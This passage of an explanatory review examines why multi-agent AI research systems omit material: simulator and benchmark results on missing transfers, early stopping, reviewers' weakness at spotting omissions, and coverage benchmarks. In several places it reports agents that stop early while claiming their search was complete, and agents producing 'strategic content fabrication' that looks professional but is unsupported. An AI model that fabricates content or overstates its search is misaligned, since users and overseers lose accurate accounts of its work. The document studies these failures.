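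The simulator combines a subtask's inputs by taking their geometric mean. Suppose assessing composers' incomes requires one result from the film research and another from the music research, both of perfect quality. With both transfers in place and no compression, the assessment scores 1. If the plan omits one transfer, the assessment scores √(1 × 0.5), or about 0.71, and the loss carries over to any later subtask that uses it. The plan's overall score averages the quality of the final results, the speed compared with the fastest possible schedule, and the token use compared with a single agent's.

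Ren and colleagues checked the simulation against real runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Across six models, with one data point for each, the correlation between the simulated score and the quality of the real work was 0.816. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.421 to 0.949. The correlation between the models' rankings by simulated score and by real quality was 0.771, which was not statistically significant. Plans that score well in the simulator probably tend to work better, but six models are too few to say how reliably.

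Ren and colleagues conclude that preserving important information matters more than adding agents. On graphs with 100 subtasks, simulated quality had almost no correlation with the number of agents (−0.021) but a correlation of 0.614 with the share of necessary transfers that the plan included. On smaller graphs, the latter correlation was between 0.807 and 0.952.

Part of this result follows from the simulator's rules, which reduce quality whenever a transfer is missing. When the researchers removed this penalty, the quality lead of a strong planner (Gemini 3.1 Pro) over a weak one (Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini) fell from 0.247 to 0.011. The correlations therefore don't establish how much a missing transfer would harm real work.

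A smaller test with real agents is more informative on that point. For 20 tasks, the researchers used the simulator to look for one additional transfer that would improve the plan, and changed nothing else. The average score of the real work rose from 3.754 to 4.150 out of 5. Some of the gain may have come from giving an agent any extra information, because the researchers compared the revised plan only with the original.

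The benchmark also measures how often models omit transfers, and this count doesn't depend on the size of the penalty. With ten subtasks, every model omitted fewer than one transfer on average. With 100, the average ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Mini. With 1,000, Claude Opus 4.8 included only 44% of the necessary transfers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included them all. Few research reports need anywhere near 1,000 subtasks, so the results for small graphs are closer to ordinary use.

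However, OrchBench uses a fixed split, so it cannot detect a missing subtopic. It also cannot detect a relation, such as the one between film and music, if the graph has no arrow for it. The models in this test received a complete list of dependencies and sometimes still failed to provide for them. A lead agent dividing an open question must also discover the dependencies, so it may well miss more.

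### Losses inside a scope that counts as done

A worker can also lose material that its brief clearly covers by stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after a single shallow pass. An external program made the agent continue in two runs, and one of them still ended with the baseline as its answer. Stopping early therefore doesn't always make the answer worse, but only further research can show whether it did.

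*CAVEAT* (2026) provides a more extreme example, in which shopping agents had to find the best product in an online shop designed to steer them towards worse ones. In all 50 episodes that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the harder version of the test, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. Research workers don't normally search sources designed to mislead them, so they may not fail this way as often. The more relevant finding is that the agents often said they had searched enough in successful episodes as well as failed ones, so a worker's assurance that it has finished may be a poor guide to how much it found.

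Early stopping is especially harmful when a worker takes an empty search as evidence that there is nothing to find. *SciExplore* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to find mutations in the RNLS gene associated with deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain. The agent ran one reasonable keyword search, saw no direct match on the first page of results, and concluded that no such evidence existed. It hadn't tried synonyms or searched a catalogue of genetic studies for the condition.

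How much an empty search proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that studies of AI and architects' fees exist, and a quick search would find them half the time. After an empty quick search, the probability that they exist is still 67%:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

If a thorough search would find them 95% of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to about 17%. A worker could report that either search found no evidence of an effect on architects' fees. The lead agent might then shorten this to "AI has had no effect", and the report would contain an error instead of a gap.

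Developers know about these problems. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), which describes a research system for companies, lists premature stopping as a recurring failure of simple multi-agent designs. In its system, each step defines in advance what evidence would be sufficient. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), the lead agent's instructions warn that workers may misread sources, stretch their conclusions or "hedge over real gaps". The warning shows that the developers were worried about these errors but doesn't measure how often they happen.

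A single agent can have any of these faults too, for example by stopping on the first page. But its searches are still in its context when it writes the report, unless the system has truncated or condensed them, whereas a lead agent has only the worker's summary. Wu and colleagues' design has each worker state any remaining uncertainty, but if a worker doesn't report that it looked at only one page, the lead agent can't tell a quick search from a thorough one.

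When a worker leaves out a find because it falls outside its brief, as the photography worker did with the musicians' copyright cases, the material can be lost even if another worker has that subject. Suppose the film worker finds a good article on cloned voices in audiobooks. Leaving it out saves space if the writing worker has already found it, but loses the system's only copy if the writing worker stopped early and missed it. The film worker has the same information in either case, so it can't tell whether to include the article. In Wu and colleagues' design, a verifier checks whether each worker's report covers its brief and has evidence for its claims, so the film report would pass without the audiobook article.

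### Why isolated workers cannot repair a gap, and whether messages would help

Workers can't see one another's briefs or findings, so none of them can tell that the others have also missed voice cloning. A worker that suspected a gap could report it only in its final report, and by then the other workers might have finished.

Letting the workers message one another is the obvious response, but it can distract them, as excessive updates did with Anthropic's early agents. Shared notes may also be read too late. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents improving the same piece of software. Both could read a common log of attempts, but one checked it only at the start of its session and then submitted the same change two minutes after the other agent, for the same score. Both noticed the duplication, yet they duplicated work again soon afterwards. The second time, one agent had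 claimed the task in the notes, but the claim could only help if the other reread the right note.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that test whether agents that can talk to each other will combine what they separately know. Each task adapts an experiment from social psychology called the hidden profile. In one, four agents who don't know that their information differs have to choose between three places of refuge. They all know that the hotels in West City have supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out West City only when combined.

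Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. To test whether the difficulty lay in sharing the facts or in using them, the researchers automatically added everything each agent knew to its first message on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything helped much less, raising accuracy on three tasks from about 23% to 47%.

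Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. The improvement was 35 percentage points with three agents and under one point with seven. The gain didn't fall steadily as groups grew, though, and most group sizes had only five to seven tasks.

The 30.1% is not an estimate of how often ordinary teams of agents succeed, because the shared facts in each task deliberately favour a wrong answer. The researchers also kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 usually solved it with all the facts and usually failed with only its own share before any discussion. Human groups in the same study also found such tasks hard, reaching 38.5% on three tasks, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on information everyone has than on information only one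 member has.

The forced-disclosure result is mildly encouraging for a system in which all the workers report to one lead agent, because that agent doesn't have to persuade them to share information. But the workers send it summaries, and a worker that knows only about the river has little reason to include the river's level among the most important findings. The music worker likewise has little reason to include the share of composers' income that comes from film.

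*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results after agents share information. The study divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents, which had to work out a common result, such as the largest number or a fully sorted list. The agents could communicate by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Across 1,620 experiments, the best of three openly available models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9%. Its success rate was lowest with shared files (31.5%) and highest with broadcasts (40.4%).

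Much of the loss came from coordination. Two GPT-OSS-120B agents had a success rate 15% to 49% lower than that of a single agent with all the data, depending on the type of task. On the most interconnected tasks, 50 agents never succeeded, while a single agent succeeded 26.7% of the time. The most common fault was submitting too early, which happened in 37.2% of the runs that the researchers classified. In one of these runs, an agent submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114.

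Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often collect enough information but fail to combine it, whereas in HiddenBench the main difficulty was getting agents to disclose it. Their evidence comes partly from the simplest tasks, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% for partial correctness but only 62% for success. On those tasks, partial correctness is the share of agents whose answer was close enough, while a run succeeds only if every agent submits the correct answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from runs where only a few agents failed to do so, which would matter less in a research system where only the lead agent writes the report.

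HiddenBench agents need to combine a handful of facts, while Silo-Bench agents may need exact data from a hundred others. Neither benchmark involves searching the web or writing a report. A lead agent with five short summaries is more like the HiddenBench agents after forced disclosure, and will probably combine whatever reaches it. A lead agent merging dozens of long reports is more like the Silo-Bench agents, and could lose a finding that a worker had reported.

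## Why checks for missing material fail

A system can check a draft before the user receives it. It might confirm that every worker has finished, confirm that every heading in the plan has text under it, or ask a reviewing model whether the draft is missing anything. The creative-industries report from the worked example is a useful test of all three checks. Its workers covered digital art, graphic design and photography, but it contains nothing on music, film or the other five subtopics.

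### Checks that use the plan as the standard

Ordinary software checks for completion by going through the lead agent's list of workers and confirming that each one has returned a report. All three have, so the draft passes. The check is useful for catching a worker that crashed or ran out of time. But it can look only for reports from workers that exist, and the lead agent never created a worker for music.

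To check the headings, the software or a model compares the draft with the plan. The plan has three headings and the draft has nine facts under each, so the draft passes again. This check would catch a synthesis step that dropped the photography section. It would also catch an empty music section if the lead agent had planned a heading for each of the ten subtopics, but the narrow plan has no music heading.

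Neither check compares the draft with T, the set of items a full answer needs. If the lead agent leaves a subtopic out of every scope, neither check can detect the omission, however important the subtopic is.

Stricter checks have the same limitation. A developer could require every worker to report at least 80% of its scope, but the three workers would still pass at 90%. Checking every citation would make the 27 facts in the draft more reliable but would not add any missing facts.

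### What a reviewer can establish

An open review, in which a model checks whether anything is missing, doesn't depend on the plan in this way. The reviewer reads the user's question along with the draft, so it can compare the draft with its own idea of a full answer. But because the draft never mentions music, the reviewer must think of it unprompted and notice that it is missing. A capable model may well do this for music, a prominent creative industry. It is less likely to think of cloned voices in audiobooks, or of a line of work that began after its training.

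*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why wrong entries are much easier to find than missing ones. Let L be the set of subtopics in the draft, and let T now be the set a full answer needs. Suppose the reviewer can always tell whether a subtopic it names belongs to T.

A wrong entry is in L but not in T. The reviewer can find every wrong entry by testing each entry in L, then delete those that fail. If L has four entries, this takes four tests.

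A missing entry is in T but not in L. The reviewer can test it only after naming it, and the draft doesn't supply the name. Suppose the reviewer thinks of music and film, finds that both belong, and adds them. T might contain nothing else, or it might also contain computer games. The reviewer's tests so far would give the same results either way, so it can't tell which is true unless it happens to think of computer games. To be certain, it would have to test every candidate outside the draft, and nobody has a list of those candidates for an open question.

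Therefore, no reviewer, whether a person or a model, can certify that nothing is missing, even with perfect judgement.

Knowing the size of T helps a reviewer notice that something is missing. In Abrams's national-parks run, a reviewer that tested Kings Canyon and deleted it would have nine parks on a list that should have ten, so it would know that a park was missing but would still have to work out which one. A question about AI in the creative industries has no known number of items to check the list against.

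The same argument applies when a system reviews a draft repeatedly. Suppose the draft has a fourth, mistaken section on AI in accountancy. Three of its four subtopics are right, so its precision is 75%. It covers three of the ten subtopics it needs, so its recall is 30%. A reviewer that deletes the accountancy section raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 30%, and further rounds of deleting errors change neither figure. The draft looks better for having passed several reviews, but it is still missing seven subtopics.

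Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer can notice missing material even though it can't certify that nothing is missing. The reviewers in their experiments often proposed items from outside the list. A suggestion to add music, for example, would improve the creative-industries report a good deal. But if a reviewer answers that nothing is missing, the developer learns only that it thought of nothing to add.

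### Judging items and listing them

Experiments can measure how often reviewers think of the missing item. Chen and colleagues first compared how well models judge items with how well they list them. They made 240 tests, each with 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task, a model had to list every word that satisfied the rule. In the other, it judged the words one at a time. They scored both tasks by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if the model finds every correct word and no wrong ones.

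Every model tested was better at judging than at listing. Among the openly available Qwen2.5 models, the smallest scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. Newer commercial models did better but still had a gap when run without reasoning, the text a model can write for itself before it answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 for judging and 0.67 for listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.96 and 0.88.

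With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.1's gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Opus 4.8's fell from 0.08 to about 0.04. This is probably because a reasoning model can apply the rule to each word before it writes the list. Even small Qwen2.5 models scored 0.98 or more when they wrote the rule as a short program and let the computer produce the list. So the weakness is easy to avoid when a compact rule exists.

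Reasoning was less reliable where no compact rule existed. In another experiment, models wrote tests for computer programs from a prose description, and the researchers measured how well the tests separated correct programs from wrong ones. Reasoning cut Opus 4.8's gap from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 didn't improve.

An open research question is more like the second case. CREAATIF's definition of the creative industries is a kind of rule, but a computer can't apply it, and people could disagree about whether it includes all software. The word experiment also gave the model every candidate, whereas a reviewer of the creative-industries report has to think of the candidates as well as judge them.

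Making several attempts may not recover the missing material. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models write each list ten times and pooled the results. The pooled lists contained at most 55% of the correct members. When the same models then judged the pooled candidates one by one, the final lists were no better overall than those from a single attempt.

### Finding planted gaps

The researchers also tested reviewing directly, using 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. They made two faulty versions of each list, one with two wrong words added and one with two correct words removed. A model reviewed each version, including the original, and stated which words to remove and which to add.

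| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Words added per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught wrong words six to seven times as often as they recovered missing ones. They added about one word even to a complete list, but they seldom added the right ones. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest model, which recovered more of the missing words but also added more than five words to the average complete list. Some of those additions may have been real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

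The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, using both the synonym lists and the lists based on simple rules. On the rule-based lists, where the correct answers are indisputable and the reviewer could see all 15 candidates, it caught 94% of the wrong words and recovered 64% of the missing ones. It also proposed removals on 64% of the faultless lists and additions on 54%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words, and the second figure is not clearly different from zero.

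That subtraction may underrate the reviewer, because it appears to compare recovering particular missing words with adding any word at all, which is easier. But the false alarms are still a serious problem for a research system. If a reviewer proposes additions to half the complete drafts, a lead agent that follows its advice will keep sending out workers it doesn't need.

The study also includes evidence from a working system that wrote school test questions and their answer keys. Among the faulty keys for open-format questions, 316 omitted a correct answer and 33 included a wrong one. A model reviewed each draft key, and over successive rounds wrong inclusions fell while omissions rose, much as the argument predicts. The figures support the direction of the effect but not its size, because the automated grader that classified these errors was unreliable. When the researchers reran it on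 answers it had failed, it failed only 25% of them again.

None of these experiments gave the reviewer a checklist of categories, a search tool or other reviewing agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that richer forms of review could reduce the six- to sevenfold difference.

### When the reviewer has the complete original

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes. They gave each model both the complete original and the shortened version and told it to list what was missing, so the model didn't have to think of the missing items itself. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line would get every answer right.

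The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed at 70%, GPT-4.1 scored 49%, and the weakest model scored 15%. All 14 date from the middle of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models. The comparison between deletions and insertions is more likely to stay useful. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. With deletions, the same models scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code. Part of the difference may be that a line about Harry Potter stands out in a poem, while a wrong claim in a research report often looks like the claims around it.

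Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each part of a text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a deleted one, because the deleted line is no longer in the text. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had deleted a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also shows the model where to look. Markers wouldn't solve the problem in a research system, because whoever placed them would already have to know about the gaps.

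### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A study of AI-drafted clinical notes is closer to the review of a real report, because the missing material is a fact rather than a line of text, and the reviewer never sees a complete version. Some doctors use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Developers check these notes with a judge, a second model that reads both the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges notice omissions, using 500 pairs of notes. Each pair has a complete note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the researchers removed a fact that the transcript established, and in the other 202 they added or altered something.

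The researchers tried eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model without reasoning. The designs differed in three ways. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten, and the researchers ran it either once or eight times.

The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note below the complete one, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.50. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

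Telling the judge to look for missing material made it flag more notes of every kind. The yes-or-no design that looked for omissions and ran eight times flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones. Changing the wording and having an optimisation program rewrite the prompt didn't produce a usable detector either.

Checking for specific facts worked better than asking an open question. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which a model first lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note. Another model drops duplicate and unsupported facts and grades the rest by how serious their omission would be. A judge then checks the note for each fact, one at a time, and records whether it is present. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. Because each check names a fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin,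 the judge doesn't have to identify it unprompted.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete ones. The researchers also found a version that needs only one model call. Its prompt, written by the optimisation program, instructs the model to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This version worked once the model was allowed to reason at length. It flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones, at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it returns only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact.

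How much a user should conclude from these results depends on how common omissions are. The table shows the chance of an omission after each outcome, calculated using Bayes' theorem and assuming, for illustration, that 20% of notes have one.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Chance of an omission if flagged | Chance of an omission if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
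| Open question, yes or no, eight runs | 42.3% | 32.1% | 25% | 18% |
| Open question, score, eight runs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 24% | 20% |
| List and verify, pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 69% | 16% |
| List and verify, single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 60% | 14% |

A flag from either list-and-verify method is fairly good evidence of an omission, but a pass from any method is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. Even a note that passes the single-call version has a 14% chance of an omission, compared with 20% before the check.

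Two further experiments show why listing and verifying helped. Giving an ordinary judge the pipeline's list of facts, while still asking for one overall score, raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.634. Separate present-or-absent verdicts on a similar list raised discrimination to 0.786. By this measure, the list accounts for about a third of the improvement and the separate verdicts for the rest.

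How the system combines the verdicts also matters. A coverage score that averaged them differed little between complete notes (95.3%) and notes with an omission (92.9%), because one missing fact in about 38 hardly changes an average. In one set of notes, a threshold on this score caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts and at the same rate of false alarms.

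Both list-and-verify methods failed when the note restated the removed fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single-call version flagged four. Similarly, a check for "music" might pass a research report that mentions it only once, in a list.

Two things make these results less certain. The researchers chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the data, although the pipeline's rule did about as well on notes they hadn't used to devise it. They also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a pipeline that does the same. However, a separately written method that also checked facts one by one reached 0.80 in paired discrimination, about the same as the pipeline.

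The weakness of the open question "is anything missing?" also depends partly on the model. Reasoning raised a plain judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A Gemini-family judge, asked openly for a score, flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of complete ones, not far behind the pipeline. A strong model's answer to the open question therefore has some value, although this judge was still much better at detecting added or altered content.

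On 261 notes from commercial scribes, both methods flagged far more than on the constructed notes. The single-call version flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 44.2% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no errors. Resetting its threshold lowered these rates to 32.2% and 5.2%. A developer would therefore need notes known to be complete, or nearly complete, to find a threshold that works.

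### From a transcript to an open question

The researchers in the clinical study defined an omission as a fact in the transcript that is missing from the note, so a model can list the possible omissions by reading the transcript. On consultations for which people had already written down the facts, the extraction step recovered 646 of 650. But no single document contains everything a full report on AI in the creative industries needs.

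The lead agent's system could still use part of the method by treating the workers' findings as the transcript, listing every fact in them and checking each against the draft. This would catch material that the synthesis dropped, such as one worker's finding about photographers' fees. But in the narrow report, all 27 facts on the list would be about the visual arts, and the draft would pass because it includes them all, even though it covers no other field.

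Listing the requirements in the user's question, as the detector in AOP does, wouldn't help either, because the question doesn't name its subtopics. The reviewer has to list them from its own knowledge, ideally before it reads the draft, and this is the same task the lead agent failed at. Suppose the lead agent and the reviewer each miss a given subtopic 30% of the time. If their omissions are independent, both miss it only 9% of the time. If they run on the same model and always miss the same subtopics, both miss it 30% of the time, and the review catches none of the lead agent's omissions. The real rate is presumably somewhere in between, but none of these studies measures it. A list drawn from outside sources would depend less on what the model recalls.

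False alarms are also harder to control for an open question. A reviewer of the creative-industries report could reasonably propose music and film, but also fashion, crafts, advertising and museums. In the clinical study, the researchers could count a flag on a complete note as a mistake. Nobody can supply research reports that are complete beyond dispute, so a developer has no equally firm basis for setting the threshold.

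A reviewer's instructions can decide the outcome of a review. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes, had a model review 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings but different instructions. The model upheld 9.3% of them under strict instructions, which told it to reject any error it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under lenient ones. In both reviews, the model could consult a transcript. For a reviewer with only a question, the standard for completeness would probably matter at least as much.

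The clinical results may be too pessimistic in one respect. The judges had to detect one missing fact among dozens, while the creative-industries report lacks seven whole subtopics, and a model is more likely to detect that music is missing than that one patient's allergy is. None of these studies tested whether a reviewer would notice a subtopic removed from a research report, so their detection rates are not estimates for research systems.

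Unlike models, human reviewers may not find omissions harder to notice than errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, finding roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task and material differ from those in the studies of models, so the comparison is only indicative, but it is good reason to doubt that omissions are always harder to notice.

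The physicians noticed some omissions but missed most of them, so the result doesn't contradict the argument about certification. They also knew from practice what a message to a patient should contain, whereas many users of research systems ask about unfamiliar fields and may not know what a report should cover.

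## What has been measured in research systems

Benchmark designers can avoid part of this difficulty by listing the items a report should cover before any system answers the question. A judge, usually a language model, then checks each report against the list, so it doesn't have to come up with the missing items itself. The share of items it finds is the report's coverage score. How well the score measures missing subtopics depends on what the designers put on the list and how they add up the items.

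### Breadth and depth over a tree

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) arranges its reference lists as trees, which helps distinguish a report that is thin everywhere from one that omits whole parts of its subject. Each tree starts from one of 48 Wikipedia articles, two from each of 24 domains, on subjects such as the temperance movement and the Cray-1 computer. For each article, Claude Opus 4.8 chose 50 linked articles as the main branches, then up to five articles linked from each branch, and then up to five linked from each of those.

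To make each test question, the model picked ten of the 50 branches, with everything below them, and wrote a query about their common theme without listing the articles. The research systems see only this query. The process produced 144 queries and 44,102 items, about 306 per query.

Each item is a relation between two linked articles. One query is about the origins of roguelikes, a genre of dungeon-exploration video games. A chain in its tree runs from the genre to the 1980 game Rogue, then to Ken Arnold, a contributor to the game, and then to curses, a software library he wrote. A report gets credit for an item only if it states the relation, so a passing mention of Arnold isn't enough.

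Let x be 1 if the report covers an item and 0 if it doesn't. For an item at the bottom of the tree, breadth and depth both equal x. For any item higher up:

breadth = 0.6x + 0.4m

depth = 0.25x + 0.75d(0.75 + 0.25x)

Here m is the average breadth of the items directly below, and d is a weighted average of their depths. The depths are sorted from highest to lowest, and each has half the weight of the one before. The report's breadth is the plain average over its ten branches. Its depth uses the same halving weights, so the deepest branch gets about half the total weight. Overall coverage is the square root of breadth times depth.

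The table applies these formulas to three invented reports. The tree has ten branches, each with one item at the top, five below it and 25 at the bottom, for a total of 310 items.

| What the report covers | Items covered | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top item of every branch | 10 (3%) | 60% | 25% | 39% |
| The top two levels of every branch | 60 (19%) | 84% | 44% | 61% |
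| Two branches in full, nothing else | 62 (20%) | 20% | 75% | 39% |

The last two reports contain almost the same number of items, but one covers part of every branch and the other leaves out eight branches. Their overall coverage differs, but the third report has the same 39% coverage as the first, which has no missing branches. An evaluator looking for missing subtopics therefore has to look at breadth and depth separately or, better, at each branch.

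Real reports show a similar contrast. On a query about the British entertainment executive Lew Grade, Grok 4.5 scored 40.3% overall and Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 38.8%. Grok's report had a breadth of 54.5% and a depth of 29.8%, close to the first row of the table. Perplexity's had a breadth of 27.3% and a depth of 55.2%, nearer the last row. Low breadth doesn't prove that Perplexity's report omitted whole branches, because ten poorly covered branches can have the same average as a few well-covered ones and several empty ones.

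Huang and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the share of branches in which a report covers at least one item. Of their measures, this is the closest to a count of coverage gaps. It gave tied scores to 26% of the pairs of reports they compared. Its rank correlation with experts' ratings of breadth was 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the formula above, and they kept the formula. They do not say how many branches a typical report missed altogether.

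### Scores of systems from 2025 and 2026

The researchers collected reports from 16 agents in July and August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall coverage, 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.5%. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest, 32.0%. Every agent scored higher for depth than for breadth, but the depth formula favours a report's best branches, so the gap doesn't show that agents research a few branches thoroughly and neglect the rest.

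Average coverage ranged from 29% on industrial subjects to 54% on software development. Each domain has only six queries on two root articles, so the industrial figure may be low because of the two articles chosen, the Birmingham Small Arms Company and the village of Saltaire.

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) used shorter lists that stay closer to the user's request. Experts wrote 100 research tasks and revised them until the scope was clear. GPT-5 then turned each task into a checklist, which other experts reviewed. One task is to find the size of the American market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025. Its checklist has nine items, including whether the report gives figures for both years and whether it covers only the United States.

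On these checklists, coverage among 17 systems from 2025 ranged from 40.7% for Perplexity Sonar Reasoning to 89.3% for Grok-4 Heavy. The best scores are far above those in DRBench Pro, although the models are about a year older, probably because the checklists mostly restate what the user requested, while DRBench Pro's trees contain hundreds of facts that the query never mentions. Such checklists can reveal a neglected request but are less suited to detecting a narrow reading of a term such as "creative industries", because the experts have already removed much of the ambiguity.

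*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks, about half in Chinese and half in English. Experts developed them from requests that hired workers wrote about everyday and professional matters. The experts also wrote 4,014 requirements for the answers. Some requirements restate the query, and others are reasonable implications of it. A report's score is the weighted share of requirements it satisfies.

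Twelve agents attempted each of 203 tasks three times in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4%, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%, and the other ten scored below 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged below 50% on 41 of the tasks. Wang and colleagues describe fluent reports that addressed the broad topic but left out requested entities, figures, dates or sources. However, the score also covers accuracy, reasoning, citations and presentation, so not all of the 36.6% that GPT-5.6 Sol lost was due to missing material.

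The table compares these benchmarks with the one in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, which has expert-written checklists for 100 tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the reference items | Systems | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DRBench Pro* | 144 | Wikipedia, selected and worded by Claude Opus 4.8 | 16, from 2025 and 2026 | 57.0% |
| *LiveResearchBench* | 100 | GPT-5, reviewed by experts | 17, from 2025 | 89.3% |
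| *LIFESEARCH* | 203 | Experts | 12, from 2026 | 63.4% |
| *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | 100 | Experts, refined with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 test configurations, from 2025 | 72.2% |

The scores in the last column are not comparable because each benchmark counts different things, so a claim that one system is more complete than another means little without the list of what was counted. Even within one study, two measures can rank the same systems differently. In the last study, the agent framework MiroFlow satisfied 72.2% of the checklist items on the English tasks, against 63.0% for Gemini's deep research system, but Gemini scored higher on a separate rating of comprehensiveness, 52.1 to 42.8. MiroFlow's checklist score also fell to 54.8% on the Chinese versions of the tasks.

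### Invented content and early stopping

Failure taxonomies, which classify what went wrong in agents' runs, add some evidence on why material is missing. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* sorts failures in systems from 2025 into 14 types. Five language models proposed labels for the failures, starting from concepts in earlier studies. The team merged the proposals into 51 concepts and then, with three experts checking samples, into the 14 types. Among the writing failures, the paper singles out "strategic content fabrication", in which an agent produces unsupported content that looks professional.

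Fabrication can hide an omission from a coverage benchmark. If a system finds no figure for the size of a market in 2025 and makes one up, a checklist item that tests only whether the report gives a figure will count it as covered. *LiveResearchBench* scores citations separately, and on market-analysis tasks its judge found an average of 43.8 cases per GPT-5 report in which a cited source didn't support the claim. Many of those claims may be true or have support elsewhere, but with so many such cases, high coverage alone doesn't show that the system researched everything it covered. DRBench Pro is less exposed to this problem because its items specify the facts the report must state.

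Yu and colleagues did not include missing subtopics among their error types for research reports, but they did count how often agents stopped too early when searching for particular facts. They gave GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B the same two tools and 403 tasks from four benchmarks. Using GPT-5 as the judge, they found that GPT-5-mini stopped too early on 174 tasks (43%) and MiroThinker on 18 (4%). MiroThinker wrote poor search queries more often than it stopped early. How often an agent stops early thus depends heavily on the model, even with identical tools.

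Early stopping didn't always lead to a wrong answer. On XBench-DS, one of the four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of 100 tasks correctly and stopped early on 75. Of the other 25 runs, 19 had no errors and six had some other error, so at least 16 of the correct answers came from runs that stopped early. An agent searching for one fact can stop before it has proper evidence and still be right. This is less likely for a worker that stops early on a broad subject, because every item it hasn't found will be missing unless the model supplies it from memory.

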